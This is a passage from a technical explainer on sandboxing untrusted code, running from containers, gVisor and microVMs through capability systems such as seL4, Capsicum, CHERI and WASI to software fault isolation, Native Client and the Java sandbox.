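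In an ordinary container, the request goes straight to the host's kernel. The seccomp filter permits `openat`, and the kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace. Docker usually combines the read-only image with a private writable layer, so the lookup passes through the code that merges them and then through the code for the disk's file system. The kernel checks permissions, returns a descriptor, and copies the data into the converter's memory when the converter reads the file. All this code runs with full privilege, so a serious flaw in any of it can give an attacker control of the host.

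gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that implements Linux system calls in the Go language. gVisor intercepts the converter's call, and the Sentry looks up the path in its own tables. If the file is in a file system that the Sentry keeps in memory, the host's file system plays no part. For a file on the host, the original design uses a broker called the Gofer, a separate process that opens the file and passes back a descriptor. The Sentry then reads the data with a system call of its own. Because the original call never continues to the host, the Sentry avoids the race that undermined Janus.

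An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in the Sentry first. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in kernels written in C. An attacker who succeeds controls only a tightly filtered process. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) counted 211 system calls that the Sentry offered to programs and 55 that it could make to the host. These 55 did not include `open` or `socket`. To go further, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in the Gofer or in the host kernel code that handles those 55 calls.

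A microVM runs the converter on a real Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, in a virtual machine with very few devices. The processor has a mode in which the guest kernel can handle system calls and manage its page tables without help from the host. To keep the guest inside its own memory, the processor translates every address twice. The guest's page tables convert a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and a second set of tables, which only the host can change, converts that into a real physical address. The second set maps only to memory assigned to this guest, so the guest kernel can't reach any other memory by changing its own tables.

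The converter's `openat` call stays inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel finds the file on a virtual disk, and if the data is already in its cache, the host does nothing. Otherwise the guest kernel requests a numbered block through a queue it shares with the virtual machine monitor, the host process that imitates the devices. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, reads that block from one large file on the host and copies it into the guest's memory without handling any file names, directories or permissions.

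Flaws in the guest kernel don't endanger the host as long as the processor's virtualization support, KVM (the part of Linux that manages it), and Firecracker's handling of the queue are correct. According to Agache and colleagues, the code for the virtual disk is about 1,400 lines of Rust, another memory-safe language. A wrapper called the jailer also confines Firecracker with `chroot`, namespaces and seccomp, in case a guest takes it over.

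A full virtual machine handles the request in much the same way, but its monitor emulates an entire PC. QEMU, which is usually paired with KVM, supports more than 40 kinds of device as well as firmware, which is why it can run Windows and Firecracker can't. The guest kernel can send malformed commands to any device the operator has attached, including ones the converter doesn't need, so QEMU's code for every attached device has to be correct.

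| Design | Code that interprets the file name | Request that reaches the host kernel | Code that protects the host from a hijacked converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | host kernel | open this path | the host kernel, behind some 300 permitted system calls |
| gVisor with the Gofer | Sentry, then Gofer | open this path (from the Gofer), read this descriptor (from the Sentry) | the Sentry, then the Gofer and the host kernel behind some 55 calls |
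| MicroVM (Firecracker) | guest kernel | read part of one large file | KVM and about 50,000 lines of Rust, then the host kernel behind 36 calls |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | guest kernel | read part of one large file | KVM and more than 1.4 million lines, which may need up to 270 calls |

The number of permitted calls is only a rough guide to how much kernel code is exposed. Anjali and colleagues ran processor, network, memory and file-writing tests in different sandboxes and recorded which lines of the host kernel each one executed. Programs without a sandbox used 7.8% of the lines, Firecracker 9.6%, ordinary containers 11.2% and gVisor 11.3%. The researchers had expected a guest kernel or a Sentry to take work away from the host. Adding one didn't reduce the variety of host code that ran, but it did reduce how often that code ran. In the memory test, for example, the host's function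 for mapping memory ran more than a million times for the container and about 5,000 times for gVisor.

These results don't show that gVisor is as exposed as an ordinary container. The tests ran well-behaved programs, whereas an attacker looks for unusual requests that ordinary programs never make. Agache and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, which favours designs that keep rarely used code out of reach. Anjali and colleagues think their method gives only a hint about security.

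### Virtual machines that behave like containers

Kata Containers, which grew out of Intel's Clear Containers, runs ordinary container images inside a virtual machine's boundary. Operators still start the images with Docker or Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines). Kata's developers began with QEMU, found that most of its code emulated hardware that containers never use, and started work on a reduced version.

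Apple announced a similar framework for Macs in 2025. It gives each container its own Linux virtual machine, with a separate kernel and file system, whereas Docker's Mac version runs all of a user's containers in one shared virtual machine.

### What the stronger boundary costs

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers on demand. Lambda had previously used virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate the programs of each customer. This wasted capacity, because Amazon had to fit many small jobs into virtual machines of fixed size. Giving every program its own virtual machine would work only if the virtual machines started quickly and used little extra memory.

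In the 2020 paper, Firecracker started a guest in less than 125 milliseconds, and one host could create up to 150 microVMs a second. Each microVM needed about 3 MB beyond the memory assigned to the guest, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. Lambda's smallest programs had only 128 MB, so QEMU would have more than doubled the memory each one used. Part of Firecracker's speed came from a stripped-down guest kernel. When Amazon's engineers used Ubuntu's standard kernel instead, starting took 900 milliseconds longer.

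Firecracker was much slower at reading from disk. It handled small reads one at a time, so it managed only about 13,000 a second on hardware capable of over 340,000. It also didn't force written data onto the disk, which made writes faster but less durable. These figures are for the 2020 version, and its developers expected to fix both problems.

gVisor starts about as fast as an ordinary container but slows down system calls. Young and colleagues measured the following times in 2019, using gVisor's faster method of interception:

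| Operation | Ordinary container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Simple call that the Sentry handles alone | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs |
| The same call, modified to involve the host kernel | – | 5.96 µs |
| The same call, modified to involve the Gofer | – | 45.5 µs |
| Open and close a file in the Sentry's memory | 2.40 µs | 28.4 µs |
| Open and close a file on the host | 2.40 µs | 518 µs |

The often-repeated figure that gVisor opens files 216 times more slowly comes from the last row. A converter that opens 20 files would take about a hundredth of a second longer. A program that loads thousands of small files would be delayed more, and Python libraries usually took two to four times as long to load from the host's file system.

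Later figures are less complete. In a post published by gVisor (2021), engineers at the payments company Ant reported that intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. gVisor's developers (2023) later acknowledged that the Gofer added significant overhead and brought few advantages for files on the same machine. They changed the design to let the Sentry open such files itself, within a restricted view of the host, so the 216-fold figure describes the older design. The change gave up some of gVisor's separation for speed, because the Sentry now needs system calls that the original design did not allow.

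The choice also depends on where the sandbox runs. According to Fly.io's post, microVMs need physical servers to run efficiently, because running one virtual machine inside another is slow. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that gVisor also runs poorly inside a virtual machine when it uses KVM to intercept calls. But gVisor's default method since 2023 relies on seccomp instead, so a company that rents virtual machines from a cloud provider can adopt gVisor more easily than Firecracker.

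### Shared folders and GPUs

To keep Firecracker's interface small, its developers took Google's crosvm, a virtual machine monitor for Chrome OS, and removed support for USB, graphics processors (GPUs) and 9P, a protocol for sharing folders. For storage, they offered only virtual disks, because file systems are large and complicated, and reading numbered blocks exposes much less of the host's kernel.

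Sharing a folder such as the upload server's `/scratch` with the virtual machine brings the complexity back, because a host process has to handle names, links, renames and permissions that the guest chooses. That process must also guard against links that change, as a browser's broker does. A shared folder carries files both ways, so a hijacked converter can leave a malicious PDF there for a program on the host to open. An operator who doesn't need a shared folder can instead copy the input to a virtual disk and copy out only the expected result. This is harder for a desktop agent such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine but is meant to work on the user's own files.

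A program in an ordinary container uses the host's GPU driver, a large body of code in the kernel. The program sends most requests to the driver through `ioctl`, a single system call whose meaning depends on the device. A seccomp filter can check the request's number but not its details.

With GPU passthrough, the host gives one virtual machine direct control of the physical card. The guest runs the driver, so a flaw in the driver endangers only the guest. But the host then depends on the card's firmware and on the hardware that restricts which memory the card can access. The operator also has to clear the card before another customer uses it. Firecracker doesn't support passthrough, but QEMU and the newer Cloud Hypervisor do, so people who need a GPU in a virtual machine usually accept a larger monitor than Firecracker.

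### Are virtual machines secure and containers not?

Randal's history challenges the common belief that virtual machines are secure and containers are merely fast. It cites a study of known flaws from 2008 to 2012 in KVM and Xen, another widely used virtualization system. Device emulation was the most common route of attack, with 34% of the flaws in Xen and 40% in KVM. About two-thirds or more of the flaws could be triggered from inside a guest, and over three-quarters gave the attacker control of the hypervisor or similarly powerful software. Randal also doubts the argument that virtual machine software is safer because it is smaller, since much of it has grown large and complex.

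Early containers also had poor security. A study of Docker's flaws in 2014 and 2015 traced most of them to the separation of file systems. These flaws could give an attacker extra privileges when Docker ran as the superuser. Randal considers many of them preventable and suspects that security was not a main aim of the early designs.

This evidence undermines the idea that virtual machines are inherently secure, but it doesn't show whether containers or virtual machines are safer. The percentages show where the known flaws were, not how many were found per hour of expert searching. MIT's lecture notes do favour virtual machines. They describe kernel flaws that let a program gain full privileges as relatively common, with new ones every year, and put virtual machine escapes at less than one a year, but give no count.

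Randal argues, more usefully, that containers and virtual machines form a spectrum because each borrows the other's methods. Firecracker uses container mechanisms to confine itself, and gVisor gives containers a separate kernel. Randal also considers Firecracker and crosvm exceptions to the complacency among virtual machine developers, because both replaced QEMU with a much smaller program in a memory-safe language. An operator comparing products learns more from which requests reach privileged code, how much code handles them, and how quickly somebody fixes bugs in that code than from whether the vendor calls the product a container.

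For running code from strangers, a microVM or gVisor is usually a better choice than an ordinary container. Containers don't always start faster than virtual machines. Randal cites researchers who modified Xen so that it started virtual machines 50 to 200 times faster than Docker started containers. Some risks remain whichever design the operator picks. Amazon turns off hyperthreading, a processor feature, on Lambda's machines because programs can leak information through hardware they share. Fly.io's engineers consider access to the internal network the most important exposure to reduce, even when the rest of the isolation is elaborate.

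### Snapshots and disposable instances

A host can save a virtual machine's entire state (its memory, processor registers, devices and disk) as a snapshot and resume from it later. Some platforms start a machine once, install the software it needs, take a snapshot, and create each new sandbox as a copy within milliseconds. For containers, Docker can more simply discard the writable layer and start again from the image, which resets the files but doesn't preserve running programs.

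Fast starts make it practical to discard a sandbox after one job. But 125 milliseconds was still too slow for Lambda while a customer was waiting, so Amazon keeps a small pool of microVMs already running. The pool's average size is the creation rate multiplied by the time each creation takes, so creating eight microVMs a second at 0.125 seconds each requires one spare.

Lambda keeps each microVM for a single customer's function, reuses it for later requests to that function, and recycles it after at most 12 hours. Agache and colleagues demonstrate this reuse with a function that adds one to a variable and returns it. The number keeps rising from request to request because the microVM's memory persists.

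If the upload server ran the converter as one such function, Amazon's boundary would not separate one upload from the next, because Amazon treats them all as belonging to the converter's operator. The operator would still have to give each document a fresh process or microVM.

Restoring a snapshot undoes only changes to what the snapshot includes. If a hijacked converter has sent an uploaded contract to an attacker, deleting the virtual machine doesn't get it back. If an agent has emailed a customer, published code or deleted records in a remote database, those effects remain after a rollback. An attacker who stole an access key from the sandbox can keep using it until someone revokes it. Files changed in a shared folder stay changed unless the operator restores them from a separate backup. If the attacker reached the host, the operator has to rebuild the host as well.

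Snapshots can also preserve or copy unwanted data and software. A snapshot taken after an attack contains the attacker's changes, and an old one restores software without the latest security fixes. Every copy starts with the same memory, including any passwords and the state of the random number generator. Two copies could generate the same secret key unless the platform gives each one new randomness before it does any work. Deleting an instance also deletes the evidence of what happened in it, so an operator who wants to investigate later has to send the logs somewhere the confined code can't alter them.

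## What changes when permission is attached to a reference?

In most of the designs so far, the converter asks for a file by name, and a kernel or broker decides whether to open it. For two files, however, the upload server's launcher opened them itself and gave the converter the open descriptors, so the converter never had to name them. A capability system extends this method to everything a program uses, so it can reach a resource only through a reference it already holds.

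### Lists on files and lists on processes

Suppose the upload server is running two conversions, which need the following permissions:

| | `41.doc` | `41.pdf` | `42.doc` | `42.pdf` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion 41 | read | write | – | – |
| Conversion 42 | – | – | read | write |

In 1971, Butler Lampson described the access matrix, a table of permissions with a row for each process and a column for each file. An access list stores one column with each file. When a request arrives, the system identifies the caller and looks for it on the list. A capability system stores one row with each process, and the caller presents an entry from its row.

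Both methods record the same table, but the table is only a snapshot and leaves out how permissions change. Miller and colleagues therefore call the common belief that the methods are equivalent the Equivalence Myth. Conversions start and end too quickly for an access list to name each one, so in practice both conversions run under one account, and the table is reduced to a single row with access to all four files. A capability system gives conversion 43 its own row when the conversion starts, without editing any file's list.

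Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) used a small programming language of their own to prove, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control and capabilities differ. In one example, a program may write to location A but not to location B, and it tries to store a reference to B in A. Access-control rules allow this because the program never writes to B, but capability rules stop it because holding the reference would entitle the program to write to B.

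The term "capability" comes from a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT. In their design, the supervisor keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records the permitted actions, such as reading or executing. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list. It can't forge a capability, because only the supervisor can write to the list.

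Jonathan Anderson traces the Unix file descriptor back to this design. A descriptor is also a position in a list the kernel keeps, but it carries authority the holder may not expect and can't give up. A program that has opened a file for reading and writing can't make a read-only copy of the descriptor for a less trusted helper. Even a read-only descriptor can let its holder change the file's permissions.

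### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is a "nearly true story" in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare's staff installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX.
2. They wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. They therefore gave it a licence to write files in SYSX.
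3. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`.
4. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed `(SYSX)BILL`.
5. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody added the licence.

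Hardy considered several fixes. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX either, since someone with proper access might want output there. It could have refused the billing file, `BILL`, by name, but somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and its user's. This would have protected the billing records, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of those authorities had nothing to do with files. At one point, Hardy's written rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

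With capabilities, the compiler would start with a reference to `STAT`, which it would use to write statistics. For debugging output, the user would supply a reference to a file instead of its name. A user with no reference to `BILL` could not pass one to the compiler.

Unix users already do something similar when they redirect a program's output. Suppose the document converter has extra rights so that it can record charges in a billing file. A user could run it in either of these ways:

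```
convert report.doc -o report.pdf
convert < report.doc > report.pdf
```

In the first command, the converter opens both files by name with all its rights, including the extra ones. A user can name the billing file as the output and destroy it, or as the input and read its contents in the PDF. In the second command, the shell opens both files with the user's rights before the converter starts, and the converter receives only open descriptors. If the user names the billing file, the shell can't open it.

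A program can still misuse a reference it properly holds. Suppose the upload server's converter holds references to every customer's output folder and chooses one using a customer number in the document. A hostile document can contain another customer's number, and the converter will then write to the wrong folder although nobody passed it a file name. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused-deputy attack, because an attacker can influence a deputy's choice indirectly. They also found conditions under which capabilities do prevent all such attacks, but a language that meets them is useless for almost any practical purpose. They proposed tracking where each value came from instead. Designers of AI agents have since tried capabilities for tool calls, in systems such as CaMeL and LACUNA.

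### Narrowing, passing on and taking back

A program can use a capability to make a weaker one, which is called attenuation. The upload server's front end has a reference that lets it read and write everything in a customer's job directory. It uses this to make a read-only reference to `report.doc` and a write-only reference to the PDF, and gives both to the converter. The converter can weaken them further but can't strengthen them.

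Delegation means passing a capability to another program. If the document contains a photograph, the converter can start a separate image decoder and give it a read-only reference to the photograph. Nobody has to create an account for the decoder or add it to a list. If an attacker uses the photograph to exploit a flaw in the decoder, they gain access to the photograph and the channel for returning the decoded image, but not to the rest of the document.

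Revocation takes more planning, because the front end can't reach into the converter and remove a reference. Miller and colleagues describe a solution that David Redell published in 1974, in which the front end hands out a forwarder instead of the real reference. Suppose a customer lets the converter fetch pictures from an online album during one job:

```
make_revocable(album):
    forward(request):
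        if album is still set, send it the request and return the reply
        otherwise refuse
    revoke():
        clear album
```

The front end gives `forward` to the converter and keeps `revoke` for itself. When the job ends, the front end calls `revoke`, and the converter's reference stops working. If the converter has passed `forward` to the image decoder, the decoder loses access at the same moment. Each request takes an extra step through the forwarder, but KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, reduced this overhead by caching the result.

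An ordinary Unix launcher can't take back a descriptor for a file once the converter has it, unless it ends the converter. It can instead give the converter one end of a pipe and relay the document's data through it, which it can stop doing at any time. The converter then has to read the document in order, because it can't jump to a particular position in a pipe.

### From KeyKOS to seL4

The incident at Tymshare convinced Hardy that capabilities were necessary. He and his colleagues made them the foundation of KeyKOS, where programs use capabilities even to reach directories. Their capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. They had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. Jonathan Shapiro, one of Miller's co-authors, built EROS along similar lines in the 1990s.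 In 2000, he and Samuel Weber published a formal verification of its method for confining programs.

seL4 combines capabilities with a proof about the kernel itself. It is a microkernel, which means that it leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary processes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Each process has capabilities for individual pages of memory and individual communication channels. The kernel also keeps track of which capabilities came from which others, so an owner can revoke one and everything derived from it without setting up a forwarder in advance.

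The 1972 panel on the reference monitor wanted a mechanism small enough to analyze completely, and seL4 comes closer to this than any mainstream kernel. In 2009, its developers finished a machine-checked proof that the C code does what a formal specification says and nothing more. According to Heiser, verifying the 8,500 lines of C took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. He estimates that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so nobody is likely to do the same for Linux.

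Later proofs connect that result to the layers above and below it. On some processor types, automatic tools check that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so a compiler bug can't undermine the result. Other proofs show that the specification protects integrity, availability and confidentiality. The company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026, according to the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

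The proofs rest on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, including the code that manages caches, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, do not overwrite the kernel, so somebody has to verify their drivers separately.

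The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take. The proofs cover only certain configurations. According to Heiser, as of March 2026 they applied only to a single processor core, and verification of a newer version that guarantees programs their share of processor time was due in 2027.

The system's designer also has to hand out the capabilities correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that the integrity proof requires isolated components to have no write access to one another. If an operator gives the converter a capability to another customer's folder, even a correct kernel will let the converter use it.

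The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people have found defects in unverified configurations, such as those for several processor cores, and small ones in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. The Foundation has an interest in seL4's reputation, but the contrast is specific and fits what was proved. Heiser goes further and says that verification takes the kernel out of the trusted computing base. The proof does give people a much better reason to trust the kernel, but the kernel is still part of that base in the usual sense of the term, because everything else depends on it working.

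The upload server's operator would need more than seL4 to run the converter, because the kernel comes without a file system or network support. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful deployments have involved seL4's creators or several graduates of their university. Newer frameworks supply some of the missing parts. Since 2024, the Chinese carmaker NIO has sold cars that run seL4. A converter written for Linux would probably run in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4. The kernel would isolate that virtual machine from the others, but Linux would still control access to the files inside it.

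### Capsicum: capabilities inside Unix

FreeBSD's Capsicum lets an ordinary Unix program switch to capabilities while running. The program first opens what it needs in the usual way, then calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode. From then on, the kernel refuses any request that uses a name from a system-wide set, such as an absolute path, a process number or a network address. The program can still use its open descriptors, accept new ones from other processes, and derive more from those it has. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave capability mode.

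Capsicum also fixes the problem of descriptors that carry too much authority. Each descriptor has a set of rights, and a program can remove rights but can't add them. A launcher for the converter would work like this:

```
input   = open the uploaded file      keep the rights to read and seek
output  = open the PDF                keep the rights to write and seek
fonts   = open the fonts directory    keep the rights to look up and read
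close everything else
cap_enter()
run the conversion
```

The converter can still open a font by name, but only relative to `fonts`, and the kernel refuses any path that leads out of that directory. FreeBSD checks the path while looking up the file, which avoids the race that undermined Janus and Systrace.

The work needed to convert a program to capability mode depends on when it opens its files. Jonathan Anderson shows the change that converted FreeBSD's bhyve, a virtual machine monitor. It adds nine lines, two of them blank. The new code loads the system's message files in advance, restricts what bhyve can do with its two standard output channels, and calls `cap_enter`. This was enough because bhyve could finish opening things by name before that call. A word processor that opens whatever file the user picks next needs a broker to open the file and pass it in. Libraries can also cause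 trouble because they sometimes open a settings file long after the program has started.

Linux has a different feature, also called capabilities, which divides the superuser's power into a fixed set of flags and gives some of them to a process. One flag, `CAP_CHOWN`, lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. The flag doesn't refer to a particular file, so a process can't use it to pass on access to just one file. Some flags are very broad, and Jonathan Anderson considers `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` effectively equivalent to full superuser rights. Capsicum's rights, such as `CAP_READ`, also start with `CAP_`, which makes the two systems easier to confuse.

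### CHERI and WASI

CHERI, a research project at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, applies capabilities to memory. An ordinary pointer is only a number, so a bug in the converter's parser can add too much to it and make the program read beyond the end of a buffer. A CHERI pointer also contains the limits of the memory it may reach and the operations it allows, and the processor checks these every time the program uses the pointer. Programs can narrow these limits but not widen them. A tag bit marks each valid pointer. Ordinary instructions can't set this bit, and the processor clears it if the program overwrites the pointer with other data.

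On such a processor, the document that would have hijacked the converter by overrunning a buffer would usually crash it instead. A developer could also confine the image decoder without starting another process, by giving it pointers only to the photograph and its own working memory. CHERI does not control files or network connections, so the converter would still need a sandbox for those. CHERI pointers are twice as large as ordinary 64-bit pointers. Developers have to recompile their programs and change any code that stores a pointer as a plain integer.

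Arm began distributing a prototype CHERI processor called Morello to researchers in 2022. By 2025, a few companies offered CHERI designs for small embedded processors, and the organisation behind the RISC-V processor architecture was working on a standard version. Ordinary phones, laptops and servers still did not have CHERI.

WASI, by contrast, needs no special hardware. It is a standard set of system functions for programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format whose programs can address only their own memory. A WASI program has no access to the file system by default. The person who runs it lists the directories it may use, and the runtime opens these and passes them to the program as descriptors, called pre-opened directories. If that person lists only `/scratch/job-42` and a fonts directory, the converter has no reference it could use to reach the user's private keys.

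Most existing programs open files by path, so WASI's standard C library translates those paths for them. When the converter tries to open `/scratch/job-42/report.doc`, the library finds the pre-opened directory that matches the start of the path and has the runtime open the rest relative to it. The runtime is an ordinary process with wider access to the host, so it has to make sure that links and upward paths don't lead outside that directory. The permission applies to the whole directory, so an operator who grants access to the user's home directory gives the converter nearly everything it had without a sandbox.

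### Objections to capabilities

Miller and colleagues argue that a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already communicate with. If no path of references connects the converter to the network, neither the converter nor anything it starts can acquire a network connection. Their argument responds to a long-standing objection that authority spreads uncontrollably in a capability system because anyone who has a reference can pass it on. They trace the objection partly to a misleading comparison with physical keys, which people can copy and hand to anyone.

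In 1984, Earl Boebert described an attack on capability systems with secret and public levels. A public program stores its capability to write to a public file inside that file. A secret program, which may read public files, reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the public file. The attack works only if permission to read data also lets a program read capabilities. KeyKOS and EROS keep data and capabilities separate, so the secret program could read the file's text but not extract a working capability from it.

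This reply doesn't apply to systems in which a capability is just a hard-to-guess string. The access keys that developers keep in environment variables work this way, and a hijacked converter that finds one can print it into the PDF. Keeping capabilities separate from data also doesn't stop a program from acting as a go-between. If the converter can read a contract and send messages to another program, it can send the contract's text without passing on its capability to read the contract.

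A capability can be revoked through the forwarder, so the simple objection that revocation is impossible is also wrong. But outside systems such as seL4, which build revocation into the kernel, whoever grants access has to include the forwarder from the start. An access list also makes it easier to find out who can read a contract, for example, because an administrator can look at the contract's list. In a capability system, the administrator may have to search every program's references. But a capability system makes it easier to find out what one program can reach, which is usually more useful to know for a sandbox.

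Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, objected on a mailing list in 2015 that Miller and colleagues had chosen their examples carefully and proposed theoretical solutions that might not work in practice. KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 show that the solutions can work in a system designed around them, but not that the rest of the world can move to such a system at a reasonable cost, a problem Miller and colleagues do not address.

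Mainstream systems have adopted capabilities only in part, probably mainly because of the work needed to convert existing software. According to Heiser, all mainstream operating systems still use access lists. Their programs, scripts and settings files refer to other files by path, and their administrators manage people's accounts. A system without paths or ambient authority would break most of this software. Capsicum avoids the problem by changing nothing for programs that don't call `cap_enter`. However, developers can therefore ignore Capsicum, and few FreeBSD packages use it.

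Hardy warned that systems mixing capabilities with older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. The mixture has worked better where one trusted program handles the names and the confined code receives only references. A browser's broker and a WASI runtime both work this way, and neither required replacing the operating system.

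## How can a language runtime contain untrusted code?

CHERI can confine one part of a process, but it needs a processor that ordinary machines don't have. Software can do something similar on any machine, either by adding instructions to the untrusted code that keep it within its own memory, or by accepting only code in a language that has no way to refer to anything outside. Both methods put the boundary inside a process, so trusted and untrusted code can call each other without going through the kernel.

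### Masking addresses

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way for programs to load extensions from other companies without risking a bug in one extension corrupting everything else. Software fault isolation keeps the extension in the same process as the program and changes the extension's machine code. Running each extension in a separate process would also have contained bugs, but even a well-tuned call between processes took a hundred to a thousand times as long as an ordinary function call.

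Suppose the upload server loads the document converter's image decoder this way and lets it write only to addresses from `0x12340000` to `0x1234FFFF`. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so all the permitted addresses start with the same 16 bits, `1234`. Before each write to an address that the decoder computes while running, the compiler inserts two instructions. If a hostile photograph makes the decoder write to `0xABCD5678`, they change the address as follows:

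```
address the decoder computed    0xABCD5678
AND with 0x0000FFFF             0x00005678   clears the first 16 bits
OR with 0x12340000              0x12345678   sets them to the region's own
```

Masking forces the write into the decoder's region and leaves an address that was already inside unchanged. It doesn't detect the mistake, so the stray write may still corrupt the decoder's own data and the picture it returns. A four-instruction version checks the first 16 bits of the address and stops the program if they are wrong, which is slower but shows a developer where the bug is.

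A hijacked decoder could try to skip the masking. Function returns and calls through pointers jump to computed addresses, so it could jump straight to the write instruction, past the two before it. To make such a jump harmless, the compiler reserves a register that only the inserted instructions may change, and every computed write takes its address from that register, so the address is inside the region wherever the jump lands.

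The compiler also masks jump targets to keep them within a separate region that holds the decoder's code. Otherwise the decoder could jump into the server's code, or write bytes into its own data region and run them as instructions. A verifier checks the finished code when the server loads it, so the server doesn't have to trust the compiler. The decoder can't make system calls, so it has to call trusted code in the server through a fixed table of entry points.

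On two computers made by DEC, masking slowed programs by an average of 4.3%. On one of them, a call into isolated code and back took 1.1 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary function call and 205 for sending a byte to another process and back. Wahbe and colleagues give a formula for the share of running time that software isolation saves compared with separate processes:

```
saving = (1 − r) × c − h × d

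c   share of time spent on calls between processes
d   share of time spent in untrusted code
h   slowdown from masking
r   cost of a call into isolated code, relative to a call between processes
```

If a program spends 10% of its time on calls between processes and the other 90% in untrusted code, masking adds 4.3% to that 90%, or about 3.9% of the total. Calls into isolated code therefore have to take at least 39% less time than calls between processes for the program to run faster. In a test with the POSTGRES database, software isolation added between 1.7% and 5.7% to the running time of four queries that used loaded code. The researchers estimated that separate processes would have added between 18.6% and 38.6%, but they assumed the slow 205-microsecond method, and a faster one would have narrowed the gap.

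All these figures come from tests that did not check reads. Without those checks, the decoder could still read another customer's document or an access key in the same process. Checking reads as well raised the average slowdown to 21.8% on one machine and 17.6% on the other. Venema (2009) notes in *Isolation Mechanisms for Commodity Applications and Platforms*, a survey for IBM, that security was not a primary goal of the original design.

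### Native Client

The DEC processors had fixed-length instructions. On the x86 processors in most PCs, an instruction can be one to 15 bytes long. If a program jumps into the middle of one, the processor decodes the remaining bytes as a different instruction, possibly an unchecked system call. In 2006, McCamant and Morrisett adapted the technique to x86 in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*. They divided the code into 16-byte blocks and allowed jumps only to the start of a block. According to Venema, programs ran 21% slower on average, and about half of the slowdown came from the padding that filled out the blocks.

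Google's Native Client used 32-byte blocks to run compiled C and C++ from web pages. As Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, explain, a validator checks the machine code before any of it runs:

1. Starting at the first address, it decodes one instruction after another and records where each begins. It rejects forbidden instructions, including system calls, and any instruction that crosses a block boundary.
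2. It accepts a computed jump only as part of a pair. The first instruction clears the last five bits of the address, so that `0x1237` becomes `0x1220`, the start of a block, and the second jumps there. Both have to be in the same block.
3. It checks that every jump to a fixed address lands on a recorded instruction and not between the two halves of a pair.

A program can reach its next instruction by continuing in sequence, by a fixed jump or by a computed jump. All three lead only to instructions the validator has examined, so hidden instructions can never run. The rules also ban the processor's return instruction, because it reads its destination from memory, where another thread could change the address after it has been checked.

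For data, Native Client relied on a feature of 32-bit x86 processors called segments, with which the hardware limits all of a program's reads and writes to one range. This made it much faster than earlier x86 designs:

| System | What it confines | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues' prototype | writes and jumps | 4.3% |
| The same, with reads checked | reads, writes and jumps | 17.6% to 21.8% |
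| McCamant and Morrisett's x86 version | writes and jumps | 21% |
| Native Client | reads, writes and jumps | under 5% |

The systems ran different benchmarks on different processors, so small differences between their results mean little. Native Client's worst slowdown was about 13%, and one program's code grew by more than half. Its developers took these measurements without the second sandbox, which they put around the first in case the validator failed. A later version for 64-bit processors, which lack these segment limits, had a somewhat higher average slowdown of under 7%.

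The validator had fewer than 600 C statements and checked about 30 megabytes of code a second. Although it was small, the developers' tests with random instructions and altered programs exposed critical flaws, and a public contest in 2009 found more. Morrisett later told The Register (2011) that Native Client was "pretty robust". But other browser makers never adopted it, and in 2017 Google announced that it would retire Native Client in favour of WebAssembly.

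### The Java sandbox

In 1995, Java brought programs called applets into web pages. Developers compiled applets to bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary processor, and the Java virtual machine carried out those instructions. Three mechanisms enforced the original policy, which gave applets no access to files and let them contact only the server they came from.

The bytecode verifier checks each method before it runs, tracking the type of every value. It rejects code that, for example, treats an integer as an object reference. Without this check, an applet could forge a reference to any object in the browser, including the one that enforces the security policy.

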